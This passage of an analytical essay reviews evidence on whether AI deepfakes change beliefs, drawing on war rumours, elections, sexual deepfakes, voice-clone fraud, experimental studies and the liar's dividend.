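Rumours of Benjamin Netanyahu's death drew on both low-tech manipulation and AI fakes. A misleading video that purported to show a strike on the Israeli prime minister's house fed a theory that he had been killed. People then offered AI images as proof that he was dead or badly hurt. When real footage of him appeared, people shared it as AI-generated. Before convincing deepfakes existed, footage of him alive would have done much to end such a rumour. The existence of AI fakes protected a falsehood that had begun, at least in part, with an ordinary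 misleading clip. A tally of AI fakes would miss this effect because it would not include the genuine footage that people refused to believe.

AI also interfered with checking, even when the recordings were authentic. Many X users ask its chatbot, Grok, whether a picture is real. Grok wrongly identified genuine footage of a devastated school in Minab, Iran, as coming from Pakistan or Afghanistan. It also mistook pictures of a 2024 missile strike in Lebanon for a festival in Spain. Paris and Donovan argued that power lies with whoever interprets a recording, and some of that power has passed to a chatbot that makes such mistakes.

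Some evidence from the same war supports the sceptics. EDMO's clearest figure for reach is for a fake that needed no AI, a made-up post in which the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, threatened to expel US forces from British bases. It began as a joke on a satirical account and gained millions of views. The claim that Israel had staged a drone attack on a British base in Cyprus also spread on X without relying on fabricated footage.

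However, military censorship had left a shortage of real pictures. Simon and Altay doubt that AI material would do better than authentic content in such conditions, but in this war it had little authentic footage to compete with. Recycled clips also filled the gap, but only AI could produce a picture of any event alleged to have happened that morning.

On 3 March, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that users who posted AI videos of armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI would lose their share of advertising and other creator revenue for 90 days. The rule targets the financial incentive to post such videos, but it has the same flaw that the Oversight Board had found in Meta's policy, because a user who posts old footage of an explosion with a false caption can still earn revenue.

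### Harm without a mass audience

Elections give the sceptics their strongest evidence, because a fake has to reach many voters to matter. Hungary's campaign in the spring of 2026 featured deepfakes of the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, an alarming AI video about the war that would supposedly follow his victory, and a fake picture of a vast crowd cheering Viktor Orbán. Coordinated networks pushed pro-government AI content on TikTok and Facebook. Magyar won even though the government's supporters used AI heavily. Nobody knows what the margin would have been without the fakes, and EDMO cites experts who thought that efforts to counter disinformation had pre-empted many of the attacks.

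Fakes aimed at minorities are harder to dismiss. In 2026 people shared AI images of a Danish school class at Muslim prayer, a Paris street supposedly wrecked by migrants, and a crowd of Indians arriving at Zagreb airport. Paris and Donovan worried most about people who cannot contest what others present as evidence about them. With these images, nobody in particular has the standing to answer, because the people shown may not exist. The story about Hamburg's music lessons had a similar effect in plain text, so the added harm depends on whether a picture convinces or angers people more than a sentence does.

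The demand argument does not apply to sexual deepfakes, which do not have to compete for voters' attention. A thousand sexual images of a thousand different women harm each of those women, even if none of the images goes viral. The images do not have to deceive anyone either, because a girl is still humiliated by a fake picture when her classmates know it is fake. Pornography was already the main use of deepfakes when Donovan testified to Congress.

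Noelle Martin's case shows that Photoshop could do the same harm before deepfakes existed. But Photoshop could not produce convincing video, or let a person with no skill make such pictures of anyone whose photograph they had. AI tools can do both, so the possible victims now include schoolgirls and colleagues as well as actresses and politicians. Fact-check figures include little of this harm because fact-checkers examine public claims. The sexualised World Cup clips that raised EDMO's count in June are a poor guide to the pictures pupils share in private chats.

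For a similar reason, the bottleneck that sceptics describe does not limit fraud. A scammer needs only one victim at a time and can reach that person by telephone or paid advertisement. Some of this fraud is an old kind of deception in which, EDMO notes, fraudsters use AI to make their offers more credible. The Philippine scams that used newsreaders' faces were of this type, though a skilled editor could have made a few of them without AI.

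AI makes more difference when the person being impersonated is not a public figure. A professional mimic could have recorded the Biden robocall, but mimics do not study the voices of ordinary people's grandchildren, and it would not pay to hire one for a single call. A voice clone requires only a recording of the person. The caller can also use it live to answer a suspicious question, which is impossible with a spliced recording. Kapoor and Narayanan's test, how much the same deception would have cost without AI, therefore gives a very different result here than it did for political fakes.

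## Does the technique change what people believe?

Simon and Altay think a "good enough" fake serves most deceivers as well as a realistic one. People who fear AI fakes expect a convincing deepfake to persuade viewers who would have doubted a crude edit. Researchers test this by showing randomly chosen groups the same false claim in different forms, such as a deepfake, a cheap fake or plain text, and comparing what each group then believes. Most of the fakes in these experiments predate current generators, so the results are a weaker guide to 2026 than to the years when researchers collected them.

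### Cheap fakes against deepfakes

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, ran an experiment with 2,085 people about invented scandals involving sex, corruption or prejudice. Some participants saw a video made with traditional editing, some saw a deepfake, and others only read the story. Both kinds of video substantially worsened participants' attitudes, emotions and voting intentions toward an innocent politician, but the text did not. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes removed it.

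*Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) reports that the politician in Dan's study was fictitious. Participants therefore had no earlier opinion of him to weigh against the video, and no loyalty or dislike that might have made them resist the correction. The video and the correction may both have smaller effects when the politician is famous. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* appeared online in February 2025, so its fakes were made by then.

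In *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, Hameleers (2024) tested political cheap fakes in one experiment and deepfakes in another, using a hostile message about immigration in both. Participants found the deepfakes less credible than the cheap fakes, and neither kind was more credible than the same message in writing. This does not necessarily contradict Dan on the power of video, because Hameleers measured whether people found a message believable rather than what it did to a reputation, as Dan did.

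Weikmann and her co-authors measured both in the most direct comparison so far. In April and May 2023 they showed 802 Austrians a social media post with a short video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One group saw a genuine, accurately captioned interview about Christian values. The other three groups saw a post claiming that she favoured Christian refugees from Ukraine. For the recontextualised version, the researchers changed only the caption. For the cheap fake they also spliced in her voice from other interviews, and for the deepfake they used an app to match her lips to an imitator's voice. The table gives average answers on seven-point scales.

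| Version | Credibility of the post | Belief that she prefers Christian refugees | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine video | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| False caption only | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheap fake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.37 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

Participants trusted the deepfake least by a wide margin, yet they believed the false claim more after watching it than after watching the genuine video. The cheap fake misled them at least as much. Only the deepfake clearly lowered their opinion of von der Leyen's integrity, but its score was too close to the cheap fake's to show that either did more harm. The false caption alone had no clear effect on belief. Recontextualisation could still mislead people in other cases, because viewers here could hear that von der Leyen never said what the caption claimed, while someone watching unfamiliar footage of a supposed kidnapping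 has no similar way to check.

Weikmann and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the false belief with a single question, which resembled an earlier one about what the post contained. Some participants may have been repeating what they had heard rather than saying what they believed. The deepfake was also "decent but not flawless", so its low credibility is partly due to the app used to make it.

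Other experiments also suggest that a fake can damage someone without convincing the viewer. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* found that a deepfake with a plausible message was much more credible than one with an implausible message, but the implausible one did more harm to the politician. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) describes a study in which Hameleers and three colleagues tested more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults. In 2021 the Americans saw a deepfake of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters. Most found it hard to believe, but their opinion of her fell anyway, especially if they had supported her. Fact-checks made people believe the video even less but did not repair her reputation. That conflicts with Dan's result, perhaps partly because the study used a real politician.

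### Video against text

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found that deepfake videos were no more deceptive than fake audio or text. They made the deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor, and tested them in autumn 2020 on 5,724 Americans, who scrolled through a news feed that might contain an invented scandal about the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that the video deceived 42 per cent of people, the audio 44 per cent and the text 42 per cent. The video made people dislike Warren only slightly more than the audio or text did, a difference that could be due to chance, and no more than an ordinary attack advertisement did.

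The content of a fake mattered far more. In a second task, only 21 per cent of participants spotted a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making a mild remark about her opponent's tax plan, but 89 per cent spotted one of Trump announcing his resignation. This supports the sceptics' view, since people can doubt even a realistic video if the event it shows is implausible. It also suggests that a deepfake of something plausible could deceive many people.

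In *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (2022), Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that video could even help people catch a fake. They asked 501 participants to judge whether speeches attributed to Biden and Trump were real, when half were fabricated. Accuracy was 57 per cent for transcripts and 86 per cent for video with sound, because participants relied more on how the speaker talked than on the words. But better technology reduces this advantage. For a later version of the study, the researchers remade the fakes with the best software of 2023, and participants identified 83 per cent of those with a voice actor and 72 per cent of those with a synthetic voice.

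An Irish experiment also found that quality mattered. Gillian Murphy and her colleagues had an undergraduate with no special training make deepfakes of Irish politicians, then tested them on 443 people. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6 per cent of those who read an invented story later "remembered" the event, compared with 14 per cent for deepfake audio or video and 25 per cent for a better deepfake from a paid service. The effect on political opinion was much less consistent. The fakes of Simon Harris made people less willing to vote for him, and audio alone had a larger effect than the paid video, but the fakes of Mary Lou McDonald did not reduce her support in this way.

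False news can be more credible with real footage than with an AI image. In December 2023, Hameleers and van der Meer gave 982 Americans false news stories as text alone, with AI images, or with real video taken out of context (*Beyond textual disinformation*, 2026). Participants found the three forms equally credible in a story about the missing airliner MH370, but they found the video version most credible in a story about the war in Ukraine. Because the AI images were stills, the video's advantage may have come from movement rather than authenticity.

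### Telling current AI video from real footage

Newer studies use much better fakes, but they test only whether people can recognise them. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 AI clips, without sound. Participants classified 60 per cent correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised 79 per cent of the AI clips animated from a still image, but only 43 per cent of those that Google's Veo 3 had generated from a written description. They also mistook 36 per cent of the real clips for AI. Overall, participants called slightly fewer than half of the clips AI-generated, when exactly half were, so the averages do not support the general bias towards suspecting AI that Sarfraz and colleagues see.

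Those clips showed landscapes, historical scenes and film-like material. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, tested something closer to wartime disinformation. They gave nine generators the first frame of a real video of a war, disaster or other crisis and had each generate a continuation. Human reviewers recognised as fake 68.6 per cent of the clips from open-source generators and 52.9 per cent of those from closed commercial ones. They recognised only 40.7 per cent of the clips from Seedance 2.0, the hardest to detect. All five reviewers judged the same 633 fakes to be real.

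Detection software did no better. Liang and colleagues tested existing AI models that specialise in detecting generated video. The models identified an average of 46 per cent of fakes, but only 1.4 per cent after the researchers simulated sharing the clips on social media.

These results make the reassuring part of the earlier experiments outdated. Viewers doubted the deepfakes of 2020 to 2023 partly because they looked or sounded wrong, and many current ones do not. But current fakes don't necessarily change more minds. In the Austrian experiment, the least credible video misled people about as much as a more credible one, so removing the visible flaws might increase deception less than one would expect from the detection figures. No published experiment seems to have compared yet how a deepfake from a current generator and a cheap fake affect belief.

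### Doubt and the liar's dividend

A fake can also do harm by making people doubt what is real. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage this doubt gives liars.

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick describe in Good Authority an early British experiment that tested whether a deepfake creates doubt. They used a 2018 BuzzFeed deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Trump, until the screen splits to show the actor Jordan Peele doing the voice. Each of 2,005 people saw four seconds of the fake, 26 seconds of it, or the whole video. The two deceptive clips did not convince more people that Obama had used the insult. However, about 36 per cent of those who saw them were unsure whether the clips were real, compared with 27.5 per cent of those who saw the full video.

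People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less, even after Vaccari and Chadwick controlled for their earlier trust. This link is weaker evidence than the difference in uncertainty because the researchers randomly assigned the clips but not the uncertainty. Some other trait may have made people both unsure and distrustful. The researchers also didn't test a cheap fake, and a skilful splice of Obama's real words might have left just as many people unsure.

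In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians can regain support by falsely calling a real scandal misinformation. In five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, 15,287 American adults read about or watched real, embarrassing statements by former politicians. Some then saw the politician make such a false claim. When the scandal was reported in text, the claim won back support. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people opposed a politician who made no response, but only 32 to 34 per cent opposed one who called the story misinformation. When the scandal was shown on video, the claim helped in only one of four comparisons. The false claims did not generally lower trust in the media.

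The best evidence for a liar's dividend, the benefit politicians get from dismissing real evidence as fake, concerns written reports, which they could deny long before AI. In 2021 and 2022, they still could not escape accountability by denying video. If AI makes a difference, it will be by making those denials work.

In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) suggest that falsely calling genuine footage a deepfake may already help politicians. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership more than a point higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology, and were more inclined to think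 the video was manipulated.

But apologizing for being drunk at work means admitting it, so almost any denial might have looked better. Schiff and colleagues had used a harder test, comparing the lie with silence. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that suspicion of the video explained only about a sixth of the lie's advantage over the apology. Comparing the lie with a plain denial would have shown how much the mention of deepfakes contributed.

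Partisanship produces some of this doubt even when the politician does nothing to encourage it. When Barari and colleagues asked people to pick out deepfakes, half of the Republicans but only a fifth of the Democrats accepted a genuine clip of Obama hinting at flexibility towards Russia after an election. The task invited suspicion, so the rates of disbelief are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary news feed, but that does not as easily explain the gap between the parties.

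Cheap fakes can also create a liar's dividend. In 2017, before most people had heard of deepfakes, the Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia by alleging recontextualisation, saying that he had seen fake photographs dating back to 2012. The slurring politicians in the German experiment could have said that someone had slowed the footage, as someone did with the Pelosi video, but anyone with the original could answer that excuse by playing it at normal speed. A person who says that AI invented the whole scene does not have to point to an original or explain how the edit worked, though this excuse depends on the audience knowing that AI can produce such a recording.

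What people know about AI can affect whether they believe a claim that a recording is fake. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol blamed AI for a leaked recording of himself, which investigators found to be authentic. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement and found that 91 per cent expressed distrust of it, though popular replies are not a fair sample of public opinion. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet imitate overlapping voices, local slang and private jokes, an argument that gets weaker as the tools improve.

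### Beyond a single viewing

In most of these experiments, each person sees one or two fakes and answers questions within minutes. In the study Petrova describes, the damage to Pelosi and her Dutch counterpart had largely faded within a week. A second viewing increased the damage among the Americans but did not make the video more believable. A campaign that repeated the attack every few days might prolong the damage, or people might tire of it.

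Survey participants also receive the fake from a researcher. Schiff and colleagues cropped out news banners so that trust in a particular outlet would not affect the answers. This isolates the effect of the lie, but it removes who vouches for a recording, which Paris and Donovan, like Simon and Altay, consider decisive. In Sudan, Mohamed also studied replies to a news presenter who had posted a fake recording of the army's commander. Distrust of the source made up 37 per cent of the reasons for rejecting the post, and the use of AI only 10 per cent. A video sent by a cousin to a family WhatsApp group would instead benefit from trust in the sender.

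The volume of fakes people see is almost as hard to reproduce in an experiment. Groh and colleagues varied the share of fakes among 20 speeches from a fifth to four-fifths and found that the share hardly changed people's accuracy. But their participants were completing a task in one sitting, while someone who sees AI videos every day for a year may stop trying to judge them.

The largest gap in the evidence is what people do after watching. A participant who feels less inclined to vote for Simon Harris may still vote for him, and many will have forgotten the video by polling day. Surveys could also understate a video's effect, because a rumour can do harm when only a few people act on it, and those few would barely change the average. No ethical experiment could test whether a video would move a crowd to attack a stranger.
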